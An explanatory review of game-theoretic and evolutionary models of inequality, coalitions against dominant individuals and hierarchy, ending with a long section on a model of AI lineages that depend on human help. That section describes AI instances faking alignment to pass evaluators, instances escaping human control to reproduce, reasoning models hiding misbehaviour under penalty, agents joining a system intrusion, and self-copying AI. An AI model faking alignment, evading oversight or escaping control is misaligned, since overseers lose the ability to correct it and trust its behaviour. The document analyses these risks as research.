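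Exploitation can last only if a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the condition holds. In the donation game, defecting gains *c* against either opponent, so the condition fails and the two learners can settle only into mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Hauert and Szabó's asymmetry in that game must therefore have a different cause, the movement of patches across the grids.

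### From the models to real populations

All these models show that equal parties can become unequal, but they provide much less evidence that real inequalities arose this way. *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* (2022) examines three defences of the cultural Red King models: that they resemble real bargaining in structure, that experiments confirm them, and that they at least show how discrimination could arise. It concludes that none of the three strongly supports the models in their present form.

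The third defence seems the most reasonable, provided its limits are recognised. A possible explanation is useful against the claim that an unequal division must reflect a difference in ability, effort or force, but it cannot show that such differences were absent in a particular case. They are plainly present in most of the partnerships that biologists and economists study.

A better test would compare many separate populations that started out alike. If chance decides which side gets the larger share, the favored side should vary from one population to another. If the same side wins nearly every time, the cause is probably some difference between the sides, such as strength, speed or numbers. Fast-evolving laboratory microbes could be tested this way, but human societies rarely offer comparable histories.

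The models suggest why an unequal convention can outlast whatever produced it. A Blue who demands 5 while the Greens still demand 6 gets nothing instead of 4, so nobody wants to be the first to resist. In the Nautilus interview *Minority groups lose when they collaborate with power*, O'Connor recommends explicit social rules that stop such differences from mattering. A rule requiring equal splits would change everyone's expectations at once. Without one, the Blues could still upset the convention if more than a sixth of them agreed to demand 5 together and could bear the losses until the Greens backed down.

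## Coalitions against dominant individuals

The Blues in the demand game can overturn an unequal convention only by acting together. In biology, a coalition is two or more individuals who act together against another, and an alliance is a long-lasting coalition. In a levelling coalition, weaker individuals combine to reduce what a dominant one can take.

### When the two weakest combine

Suppose three animals with strengths of 5, 4 and 3 compete for 12 units of food. The strongest can beat either of the others alone, but the two weaker animals have a combined strength of 7 and can beat it together. For joining to be worthwhile, each must also gain more food than it loses by fighting. Suppose each loses the equivalent of 5.5 units in the fight. If they divide the food in proportion to strength, the weakest gets 3/7 of it, or about 5.1 units, and would be better off not joining. An equal split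 would give each of them 6 units, a net gain of 0.5.

Either of them could also side with the strongest. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara, 2024) analyses this choice. Two of the three animals fight, and the third helps one of them or stays out. A coalition's strength is multiplied by a factor for how well its members fight together, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the resulting total strength. The table gives the helper's average gain if winners share the 12 units in proportion to strength and each animal on the losing side loses 2.4.

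| Helper | Teamwork factor | Helps the other weaker animal | Helps the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Strength 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Strength 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Strength 3 | 2 | 3.16 | 3.12 |

A strong ally wins more often but takes more of the food. With a factor of 1 these effects cancel out, and the helper prefers the strongest animal only because the helper loses less often with it as an ally. The two weaker animals both prefer each other as allies only when the factor is above 1.8. With a factor of 2, the strongest animal does worst, earning an average of 2.8 units across the three possible fights, while the others earn about 3.1 each.

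Which coalitions form also depends on how the winners share the benefit. Ihara's model never predicts that the two weaker animals will form a coalition if the winners split the benefit equally, or if each gets the full benefit, as when a victory raises both allies' rank.

### Why coalitions fall apart

Now suppose that any two of the three animals are certain to beat the third and can seize all 12 units. However the units are divided, some pair could then gain by overturning the division.

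| What happens | Strongest | Middle | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest takes everything | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| The other two combine | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| The strongest offers the middle one 7 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| The weakest offers the strongest 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

When three animals divide 12 units and any two can overpower the third, coalitions can keep changing forever. In any division, at least one animal has 4 units or more, so the other two have at most 8 between them and can both gain by seizing all 12. Even after an equal split, two animals with 4 units each can take 6 each.

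Being the strongest gives no advantage here, because any two of the animals can beat the third. If the strongest had a strength of 8 instead of 5, the other two could not beat it together, and it could keep everything. A levelling coalition is therefore possible because any pair can beat the third animal, but this also makes the coalition unstable.

### What holds allies together

Allies are harder to separate when they are related. Suppose the two weaker animals have 6 units each, and the strongest tries to win one of them over. If the allies are unrelated, that animal will desert for anything above 6. If they are full siblings, with a relatedness of 0.5, it counts its ally's loss of 6 as a loss of 3 to itself, so it will desert only for more than 9.

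Repeated contests have a similar effect. Suppose an alliance earns each member 6 units per contest, and a deserter never finds another ally. A member gains by deserting for a one-time offer of 7 units only if the chance of another contest is below one in seven. Even an offer of all 12 units is not worth taking if the chance is above one-half. But if deserters can easily find new allies, they lose much less by deserting.

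Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026), in *Social interdependencies*, argue that regular partners come to depend on each other's help, so exploiting a partner too heavily becomes self-defeating. Grooming helps primates build such bonds. Many studies have found that a primate is more likely to help another that has recently groomed it.

A shared enemy makes splitting up more dangerous for every member of a group. Among chimpanzees, fights between communities kill an estimated 69 to 287 of every 100,000 individuals a year, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*.

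Easily made weapons help coalitions by making attacks less dangerous. If spears reduced the harm from losing in the earlier example from 2.4 units to 0.6, the two weaker individuals would both prefer each other at a teamwork factor above 1.2 instead of 1.8. However, a dominant individual who controls the weapons can use them against a coalition.

### Levelling coalitions among male primates

Pandit and van Schaik (2003), in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, examine when lower-ranking males can reduce the share of offspring fathered by the top male. Their model assumes the following:

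- Males have fixed ranks, and each male's share of offspring is a constant fraction smaller than that of the male just above him.
- The total is fixed, so one male's gain is another's loss.
- A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' current shares, because males with more at stake fight harder.
- A coalition forms if it is stronger than the top male and every member gains from a more equal distribution. High-ranking males do not form a coalition in return.

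If each male's share is half that of the male ranked just above him, the males below the top male have 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of his share. These fractions always add up to less than 1, so no coalition can match him. Levelling is therefore impossible when the share drops by 50% or more per rank. The next table applies the model's two conditions to a group of 11 males.

| Drop in share per rank | Males that gain from slight levelling | Smallest coalition of such males that outmatches the top male |
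|---|---|---|
| 20% | Rank 4 and below | Three males (ranks 4–6) |
| 30% | Rank 4 and below | Six males (ranks 4–9) |
| 40% | Rank 3 and below | None |
| 50% | Rank 2 and below | None |

Where the top male takes the most, nearly everyone else would gain from levelling but they are too weak to achieve it.

The model predicts that middle- and low-ranking males will form coalitions, usually with others close to them in rank, and field studies of baboons support this. In one study, 83% of coalitions included males of adjacent ranks. Male baboons form coalitions throughout East Africa, where rank has a fairly modest effect on how many offspring a male fathers, but not in southern Africa, where top males tend to monopolise breeding.

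The model is much less successful at predicting coalition size. In a group of 11, the model's workable coalitions most often had six members, but real baboon coalitions averaged 2.11, 2.12 and 2.85 males in three studies. Pandit and van Schaik added a penalty for coordination, which made coalitions smaller but limited them to lower-ranking males than those observed in the field. They suggest that baboons may lack suitable partners, since most participants are past their prime. Sharing is also difficult because only one ally can end up with the female, so each has to rely on getting his turn later.

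Ihara objects that the model rules out coalitions of stronger males against weaker ones, which male primates form more often than levelling coalitions. These are some of the counts Ihara compiled. In mixed coalitions, one ally ranks above the target and the other below.

| Species | Against a lower-ranking male | Mixed | Against a higher-ranking male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, first study | 1 | 4 | 8 |
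| Chimpanzees, second study | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Vervet monkeys | 15 | 19 | 28 |
| Crested macaques | 88 | 24 | 16 |
| Bonnet macaques | 594 | 435 | 159 |

Chimpanzees sometimes form coalitions against higher-ranking individuals. They did so in 13 of 32 cases, which are too few to show how typical this is. Coalitions are hard to study because they are rare. In *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi‐Free‐Ranging Chimpanzees*, males joined one about every 25 hours of observation and females about every 50.

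### From a few allies to the whole group

Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, simulated how occasional help could grow into lasting alliances. Individuals of very different fighting ability get into fights, and others who notice may join in. None of them calculates costs or benefits. At first, onlookers help a given fighter with a probability of 5%. They then become more attached to those they have won alongside, and so more likely to help them, and less attached to those they have fought. Both effects fade with time.

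A coalition's strength is its members' average strength multiplied by the square of their number. Two animals with strengths of 4 and 3 would have a joint strength of 3.5 × 2² = 14 and a 74% chance of beating an animal with a strength of 5. For a pair, this rule is the same as a teamwork factor of 2 in Ihara's model.

Alliances appeared suddenly once groups were large enough or individuals noticed enough of one another's fights. Members of the same alliance did about equally well, regardless of their fighting ability. But the group as a whole did not necessarily become more equal, because members of different alliances could fare very differently.

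Equality spread to the whole group when newcomers inherited the attachments of a parent or role model. Members of large alliances won more fights and so had more heirs, and within several generations a single alliance could include everyone. In some simulations, this alliance was fairly stable while at least one outsider remained but quickly broke up once it included everyone, because its members had only one another left to fight.

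Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that larger brains could have pushed early humans past the threshold by improving their memory, awareness of conflicts and ability to attract allies. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether apes and humans fall on opposite sides of it. *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* gives a reason to doubt the role of larger brains, since brainpower does not explain which other primates form such coalitions.

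### Foragers who restrain would-be dominants

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm made the best-known case for levelling coalitions in humans in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). Most hunter-gatherer societies that anthropologists have described are egalitarian, with weak leaders who mainly help the group reach agreement. Boehm argued that some people in these societies still try to dominate others, but the rest of the group jointly stops them, with sanctions ranging from ridicule to exile and execution.

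Boehm inferred that prehistoric foragers did the same, but this is harder to establish. Recent foragers may be a poor guide to earlier ones, and some were far from equal. On the Northwest Coast of North America, slaves made up 7–15% of a typical foraging community, according to *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*. Pandit and van Schaik also doubt that human levelling needs the special causes Boehm proposed, such as hunting weapons and moral communities. They argue that most foraging men have one wife, which leaves less to monopolise, and that language makes large coalitions easier to organise.

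Boehm also proposed that these coalitions changed human nature. Wrangham (2021) summarises the argument in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*. When bullied men became able to kill the strongest member of their group safely, they could kill anyone. A reputation for violence, selfishness or even bringing bad luck became dangerous to have, so natural selection favoured people who cooperated and followed norms.

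Chimpanzees also sometimes kill members of their own group, but they have not evolved to be less aggressive. Wrangham thinks this is because only humans have enough language to plan a killing in secret, which makes it easy and safe for the killers. He doubts that weapons made the difference. Skeletons suggest that humans began to evolve a less aggressive temperament about 300,000 years ago, but they already had sophisticated spears by 400,000 years ago, and the earliest known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old. Morality also cannot explain why the killings began if it evolved because of them.

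Wrangham accepts that nobody knows how often people carried out executions in the distant past. The theory also lacks a formal model of when subordinates gain by killing a dominant individual. A dominant who contributes a lot to joint efforts may be more useful to them alive, but Wrangham assumes that subordinates always gain by killing a selfish dominant if the risk is low enough.

Ihara suggests that coalitions may have reduced aggression much earlier. Males of *Ardipithecus ramidus*, which lived more than four million years ago, already had small canines, although other researchers attribute this to monogamy. In Ihara's model, coalitions can select against strength only when the allies share a fixed prize, such as matings, and fight well enough together, neither of which requires language.

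### Coalitions that serve the strong

A group that can kill a bully can also kill a critic or a rival, so execution can protect dominance as well as prevent it. Weaker individuals may also gain more by helping the dominant individual than by opposing it. Subordinate male chimpanzees that support the top male have more mating success, according to earlier studies cited in *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees*.

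Coalitions can also take from outsiders. Males of the Ngogo chimpanzee community in Uganda killed members of neighbouring groups and expanded their territory. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) found in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* that the community's females afterwards became more fertile and more of their infants survived. The armed groups that taxed villages in eastern Congo were also coalitions that took from outsiders.

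Human exploiters can make unequal arrangements last by building institutions. Wells (2023), in *An evolutionary perspective on social inequality and health disparities*, points out that exploiters maintain these institutions with some of what they extract from the exploited.

### Why followers might accept a despot

If foragers could restrain would-be dominants, the rise of despots in many farming societies needs explaining. A leader needs a surplus to pay for an army, but people who can still resist have no obvious reason to hand over that surplus. Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, propose that people first followed leaders voluntarily and later found it hard to stop.

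In their model, people inherit a preference for living with or without a leader. Both kinds of group try to produce a surplus, for example by building an irrigation system. Coordination becomes harder as a group grows, but less so with a leader. In one of the main simulations, the chance of producing a surplus is *e*^(−0.1*n*) without a leader and *e*^(−0.01*n*) with one, where *n* is the number of people.

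| People in the group | Chance without a leader | Chance with a leader |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 40 | 2% | 67% |
| 80 | 0.03% | 45% |

If the leader of 40 people keeps 60% of any surplus, the followers still get an average of 27% of a full surplus, compared with 2% without a leader. This is exploitative cooperation, and people who accept it leave more descendants than those who refuse.

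A surplus also lets a group support more people, who can then produce a larger surplus. In one simulation, groups of about 40 people grew to as many as 80 once they had leaders. The larger groups competed with leaderless neighbours for space and other resources, and eventually made living without a leader unviable. When a surplus could increase group size only a little, hierarchy spread but later collapsed. Followers who can no longer live without a leader resemble the victims in Law and Dieckmann's model, because they depend on an arrangement that has destroyed their alternative.

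How much the leader keeps depends on how dangerous it is to leave the group. If followers' children can move to another group safely, they abandon greedy leaders, and leaders evolve to share most of the surplus. If one in five dies in the attempt, followers tolerate greedier leaders, and leaders keep more. Subordinate fish and wasps face a similar choice about whether to leave a group.

Powers and Lehmann cite historical cases that fit this prediction. Early states arose in Peru's narrow valleys, where farmers had little other land to move to, but less readily in the Amazon basin, where land was plentiful. Deserts on both sides of the Nile may likewise have helped the pharaohs extract a large surplus. The Northwest Coast also fits, because its dense, settled populations depended on a few salmon runs that chiefs could control, and dissatisfied followers had nowhere else to go.

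These cases link despotism to difficulty in leaving a group, but they do not show how despotism began. Boehm comments in Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014) that there are good descriptions of societies before and after the transition, but not during it. The model also assumes that leaders greatly improve coordination, and hierarchy does not spread when they improve it only slightly. *Playing the political game* offers a related explanation, in which hierarchy evolves because larger groups find it harder to negotiate rules.

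Powers and Lehmann's model does not simulate coalitions among followers, so it cannot explain why those coalitions stopped working. In *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022) point to stored food and weapons, which can let one person control large quantities of resources. Gavrilets and colleagues similarly speculate that control of such resources came to matter more in a fight than the number of allies.

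### Avoiding bullies without a coalition

If leaving a partner is easy, people may not need a coalition. In *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021), simulated individuals repeatedly choose someone to visit, and the visitor and host then contest a resource. Each fights or yields, and learns from experience whom to visit and whether to fight. In the main examples, the higher-ranking of the two receives the following payoffs.

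| | The other fights | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | *f* | 1 |
| **Yield** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The lower-ranking individual has the same payoffs, except that it gets 0 if both fight, so *f* measures how much rank matters. When *f* is low, the population can avoid conflict with a simple convention, such as visitors fighting and hosts yielding. When *f* is above 0.4, the top-ranking individual does best by always fighting, and becomes a bully.

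When individuals met at random, more became bullies as *f* rose. In groups of 20, the convention collapsed when *f* was about 0.7, and the top half always fought while the bottom half always yielded. When individuals could choose whom to visit, they learned to avoid hosts who would fight and win, and they did not have to communicate or organise a joint response. Most then kept to the convention however high *f* was, and no more than about 20% became bullies.

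In another version, rank depended on accumulated earnings. Bullies lost visitors, earned less and fell in rank. They then learned to yield as hosts, attracted visitors again and rose. Individuals ended up spending about equal time at each rank, so long-term inequality disappeared. Both individuals in an encounter fought about 11% of the time, compared with 31% when individuals met at random and ranks were fixed.

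This result depends on bullying doing little harm. Bullies receive few visitors, but they can still visit hosts, who cannot turn them away. A host who yields earns 0.4, which is better than having no visitor, so low-ranking individuals with many visitors can become rich. The assumption fails when armed men raid a village at night, because the village gains nothing from the encounter.

Foley and colleagues also note that bullies cause more trouble when people cannot freely change partners. When people change partners slowly or rank matters little, the cycles of rising and falling rank can become so long that inequality is practically permanent. The subjects of a despot in a narrow valley cannot visit someone else instead, so they still need a coalition to restrain him.

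## A model of AI systems that depend on human help

AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs, though they may become better at managing without them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine whether this dependence could lead natural selection to favour AI systems that benefit people. The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly because they would need us. In Lo and Zhao's model, Butler's suggestion holds only if people direct their help accurately towards the systems that benefit them, and only while those systems are poor at repairing themselves.

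### What reproduces

In the model, an AI instance is the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model. A larger system counts as several instances. A lineage is a group of instances that share an inherited policy, such as the members of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. An instance's offspring are the instances that its revenue and other resources support in the next cycle.

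In each cycle, an instance either puts all its resources into making more instances (the self-directed action) or spends a fraction of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work (the aligned action). "Aligned" describes only what an instance does, since the model leaves out its goals. The inherited policy is the probability that an instance takes the aligned action, which in a large lineage is also the share of instances that take it.

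A failure occasionally hits all of a lineage's instances at once, because they share hardware, infrastructure and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). People may then restore some instances, and the lineage may be able to restore some itself. Its capacity to do so is its outside option after a failure.

### Why shared benefits do not help the provider

Suppose each instance in two lineages leaves 1.1 offspring per cycle. The first lineage starts to use 5% of its resources for a service that makes people richer, and people respond by building 10% more computing capacity for every AI system. Each instance of the first lineage now leaves 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.95 ≈ 1.15 offspring, and each instance of the second leaves 1.21. Both lineages grow faster, but the first loses 5% relative to the second in every cycle. After 50 cycles, or about one human generation, the ratio of the first lineage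 to the second is 8% of what it was at the start.

Making the benefit larger would not change this. Even if AI systems could not exist without the service, every lineage would gain equally from it, while only one would bear the burden of providing it. Selection can favour the service only if the provider gets something its competitors do not.

In the model, selection can favour alignment when people preferentially help aligned AI systems. People help an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. If *s* is one-half, they help both kinds equally often, and selection does not favour any alignment.

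### Alignment as insurance

Preferential help after failures can make alignment worthwhile even if people give nothing in normal times. The result depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of a lineage-wide failure in a cycle | 0.02 |
| *c* | Fraction of an instance's normal resources that aligned service uses up | 0.05 |
| *s* | Accuracy with which people target their help | 0.95 |
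| *r* | 2*s* − 1, the difference between an aligned and a self-directed instance's chance of help | 0.9 |
| *hH* | Extra offspring after a failure for an instance that people help | 1 |
| *hA* | Offspring after a failure through the lineage's own repairs | 0 at first |

The next table shows three lineages that each start with 1,000 instances and go through 100 cycles. Failures occur in two of the cycles. A self-directed instance leaves 1.1 offspring in a normal cycle.

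| Aligned share | Offspring per instance in a failure | Offspring per instance in a normal cycle | Instances after 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 1.10 | 28,000 |
| 35% | 0.365 | 1.08 | 269,000 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 1.045 | 67,000 |

Self-directed instances leave slightly more offspring on average (1.08 per cycle) than aligned ones (1.04). But growth compounds, and the two failures together cut the entirely self-directed lineage to one four-hundredth of its size. The mixed lineage grows slightly more slowly in normal cycles but avoids such losses. Alignment works like insurance, with *c* as the premium and human help as the payout.

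To find the best mixture, Lo and Zhao maximise the average logarithm of growth, which determines how fast a lineage grows in the long run. If *f* is the aligned share and *m* is a self-directed instance's offspring in a normal cycle, this is

*p* × log[(1 − *s*)*hH* + *hA* + *f* *r* *hH*] + (1 − *p*) × log[*m*(1 − *f* *c*)]

The first term rises with *f* and the second falls. At the best mixture, a slight increase in *f* adds as much to one as it takes from the other, which gives

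aligned share = *p* ÷ *c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) ÷ *r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA* ÷ *hH*) ÷ *r*

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, 40% in the example. The second term subtracts 5 percentage points because some help reaches self-directed instances, which give nothing in return. This leaves about 35% for a lineage that cannot restore itself. The third term subtracts more the better a lineage can repair itself.

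| Lineage's own capacity, compared with the human one | Aligned share at 95% accuracy | Accuracy needed for any alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 78% |
| 10% | 24% | 83% |
| 20% | 13% | 89% |
| 32% | 0% | 95% |
| 41% | 0% | No accuracy is enough |

Alignment disappears long before the lineage can repair itself as well as people can. Greater reliability also weakens the incentive for alignment. If the chance of failure falls below about 0.3% per cycle, the aligned share is zero in this example even without self-repair, because the insurance no longer makes up for the disadvantages of alignment.

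People can also reward aligned instances in normal cycles with resources such as data or hardware. Let *B* be the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal resources. If *rB* is at least *c*, aligned instances do at least as well as unaligned ones in every cycle, and selection favours full alignment. Hamilton's rule for helping relatives has the same form, with relatedness in place of targeting. In the example, a reward of 5.6% is enough for full alignment, and a reward of 3% raises the share of aligned instances from 35% to 82%.

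Regular rewards are therefore much more effective than rescue after rare failures. They may also be closer to how AI companies work today, since customers pay for services they find useful. But a service that benefits the customer can harm other people, so paying customers do not necessarily reward alignment as the model defines it.

### How the arrangement can erode

Selection can favour self-repair over service to people if a lineage can invest some of its resources in its own capacity for repair. In the example, each 1% of resources spent on aligned service brings extra help worth 18% of the human capacity. If 1% spent on self-repair adds more than that, selection favours self-repair and the aligned share drops straight to zero. With a return of 20%, the lineage would invest about 1.8% of its resources in self-repair, roughly what it had been spending on service. It would be as cautious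 as before but would provide no service to people.

Growth in the number of AI instances can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances after a failure, each instance's chance of rescue shrinks as the population grows. In the example, a lineage whose own capacity is 10% of human capacity has an aligned share of 24%. If the population doubles, the lineage's own capacity equals 20% of the human help available per instance, and the aligned share falls to 13%. The share falls to zero if the population slightly more than triples. This loss becomes permanent if the lineage can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures reduce the population again and alignment may return.

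Dilution is a more serious problem for some kinds of help than for others. Replacing hardware for one instance leaves less hardware for others, but a software patch can repair any number of copies. Lo and Zhao assume the first kind of help when they study dilution and the second when they study how the two populations grow together.

People may also stop targeting their help. Checking which AI systems deserve help takes effort, and those who leave the checking to others still enjoy the benefits. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who target and those who help indiscriminately. In the example, if those who target are 95% accurate and the rest are no better than chance, more than 61% of people must target before selection favours any alignment. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, those who target have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If they keep some of the benefit for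 themselves, targeting can spread, but only once enough people already do it.

This last argument is the least convincing of the three because it treats targeting as an inherited trait that changes over human generations. People can learn to check AI systems within a few years, and a government can fund the checking through taxes so that nobody avoids the cost. But the basic difficulty remains, since voters and governments may also prefer to let someone else pay.

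### Too little alignment for people to survive

The aligned share that maximises a lineage's growth may be too small to keep people alive. In the model,

human growth rate = growth without AI + influence of AI × [benefit × *f* − harm × (1 − *f*)]

The influence of AI rises with the number of instances per person. If that influence has no upper limit, the human population keeps growing only when the aligned share of AI activity exceeds harm ÷ (benefit + harm). If self-directed activity does half as much harm as aligned activity does good, the required share is one-third, so the 35% in the example is barely enough.

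| | Needed for any alignment | Needed for a one-third aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of human help, with no self-repair | More than 78% | More than 94% |
| Lineage's own capacity compared with the human one, at 95% accuracy | Less than 32% | Less than about 1% |

Between these limits, AI systems still do some good, but people fare worse as the systems multiply. If the AI population can also outgrow the human population without human help, the human population eventually falls to zero.

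Lo and Zhao show that, under their assumptions, an AI population that depends entirely on people to restore it cannot drive human numbers to zero. As human numbers fall, people can restore fewer AI instances, so the next failure destroys more of the AI population and human numbers recover. However, the model allows a population to recover after shrinking to any fraction of its former size, and real people might not survive such a collapse.

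Chance can decide the outcome when a lineage has some capacity for repair and human help grows with human numbers. People benefit if their numbers rise before AI becomes too influential. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations. Lo and Zhao show a successful run with five failures in the first human generation and an unsuccessful run with only one. Early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI.

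Nobody has a record of failures that destroy every instance in a lineage unless someone restores it, so *p* is little more than a guess and these figures are not forecasts. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no self-repair and no regular rewards. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations and enough for human survival in 2.4%. The second figure rose to 36.4% with regular rewards of 20%, and to 99.7% without rewards when they made all the ranges more favourable. These percentages are not probabilities, but they show how much the results depend on the assumptions.

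### Why strict penalties can backfire

People do not have to rely on help and rewards, because for now they largely decide which AI systems to run. They could restrict the reproduction of systems that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four inherited responses to such a penalty:

- **Self-directed** instances carry on as before and usually pay the penalty.
- **Compliant** instances provide the service, at a cost of 10% of their offspring.
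- **Display** instances remain self-directed but spend 15% on passing as aligned.
- **Escape** instances spend 20% on reproducing outside human control.

Evaluators misjudge 10% of self-directed and compliant instances. The table gives each type's offspring as a fraction of what a self-directed instance would leave if there were no penalty.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Type that selection favours |
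|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Display |

Selection favours real compliance only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weak penalty lowers fitness less than compliance does. A very strong one also hurts compliant instances, because evaluators wrongly punish one in ten of them, while display instances always pass. Without these errors, even the harshest penalty would favour compliance in this model, because faking lowers fitness more than the service itself does. With an error rate of 30%, no penalty would favour compliance.

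When the penalties end, a population of display instances suddenly looks much less aligned, although no instance has changed its behaviour. Real compliance can also decline. If people then help indiscriminately and the service puts fully aligned instances at a 5% disadvantage per cycle, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its former value within 50 cycles, as in the earlier example.

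Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The result supports the general point about penalties, but the experiment involved training models, without any competition between lineages.

Control also requires people who can work without AI. In an extension of the model, these independent people are less productive in normal times but protected when AI fails. If they have 30% fewer children in normal times, and in 3% of human generations AI fails so badly that only they have children, selection keeps just 10% of people independent. Selection keeps fewer people independent when AI is more dependable. If the penalty society can impose is proportional to the share of independent people, it may become too weak to favour compliance.

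### Copies that act together

The insurance argument relies on instances acting independently, so that a fixed share of a lineage is aligned in every cycle. But copies of one model may all make the same choice. The lineage then cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none.

Coordination can raise or lower alignment. In the 100-cycle example, the fully aligned lineage outgrew the fully self-directed one, so if mixing is impossible, selection favours full alignment rather than 35% alignment. This holds only while the lineage's own capacity for repair is below about 3% of the human capacity. Independent instances keep some alignment until their capacity reaches 32% of the human level.

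Real systems probably fall somewhere between independent agents and fully coordinated ones. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The rest did not take part, so the group fit neither extreme. Han, Leibo and colleagues point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) that models of mixed human and AI populations usually assume independent agents, although companies or interest groups may own many agents and coordinate them.

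### Whether AI systems undergo natural selection

Natural selection requires inherited differences that affect how many offspring individuals leave. AI systems meet this minimal definition because model families differ, copies share their weights, and some families receive more computing power than others. The dispute is about how far people direct the process.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development is more like domestication. Developers plan ahead and can select for docility and obedience, as breeders do, so even fierce competition between companies wouldn't necessarily produce selfish machines. They agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could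 be very dangerous.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the evolutionary methods used in leading AI development are of the breeder kind, because people define the tests and decide what to copy at each stage.

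Müller and his colleagues answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can also go wrong. Breeders of complex AI systems have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Müller and his colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability could lead to uncontrolled evolution.

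Both sides have a point, because self-copying is only one condition for an ecosystem scenario. Copies must also obtain computing power, pass on their differences and avoid removal for many generations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a system is evolvable enough to require controls. Without such thresholds, each side can describe the same system as domesticated or nearly wild.

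In Lo and Zhao's model, people's penalties shape selection while people control reproduction. When that control ends, only help and rewards remain. The model's least certain assumption is that a lineage's policy then passes largely unchanged from one cycle to the next. But developers can rewrite a policy during training. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also notes in its account of *Evolvable AI* that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design rather than through random mutations.

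Without deliberate changes, selection in the model can be very slow. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation after control ended, although its long-run value was between 20% and 48%. The share typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to get close to that value. AI technology is unlikely to stay the same for that long, so the model is more useful for identifying the direction of selection than for predicting where AI systems will end up.

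### Partners or parts of one individual

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, asks when people and AI systems can form a stable partnership. The model uses linked equations for the physical, psychological and social sides of the relationship, with governance as a stabilising force. In simulations, too little or too much governance could lead to domination, an arrangement with little benefit, or restrictions on AI development. Moderate governance led to coexistence with almost no domination.

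That conclusion depends partly on the model's assumption that governance is a stabilising force. A stable balance also may not survive competition. A lineage that contributes less than the others could spread, and the people who contribute to governance could leave that to others. Lo and Zhao address both problems, though with a much simpler model of society.

More radically, people and AI systems might stop being separate parties. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) considers whether the growing dependence between humans and AI could create a new unit of evolution. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells.

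Such a merger requires joint inheritance. An earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), proposes that parents' AI devices could pass their algorithms to devices assigned to the parents' children. An algorithm that helped a family raise more children would then spread with that family. Because its benefits would return to its own copies, people would not have to identify and reward aligned systems. *Paramecium* similarly passes its algae to its daughter cells.

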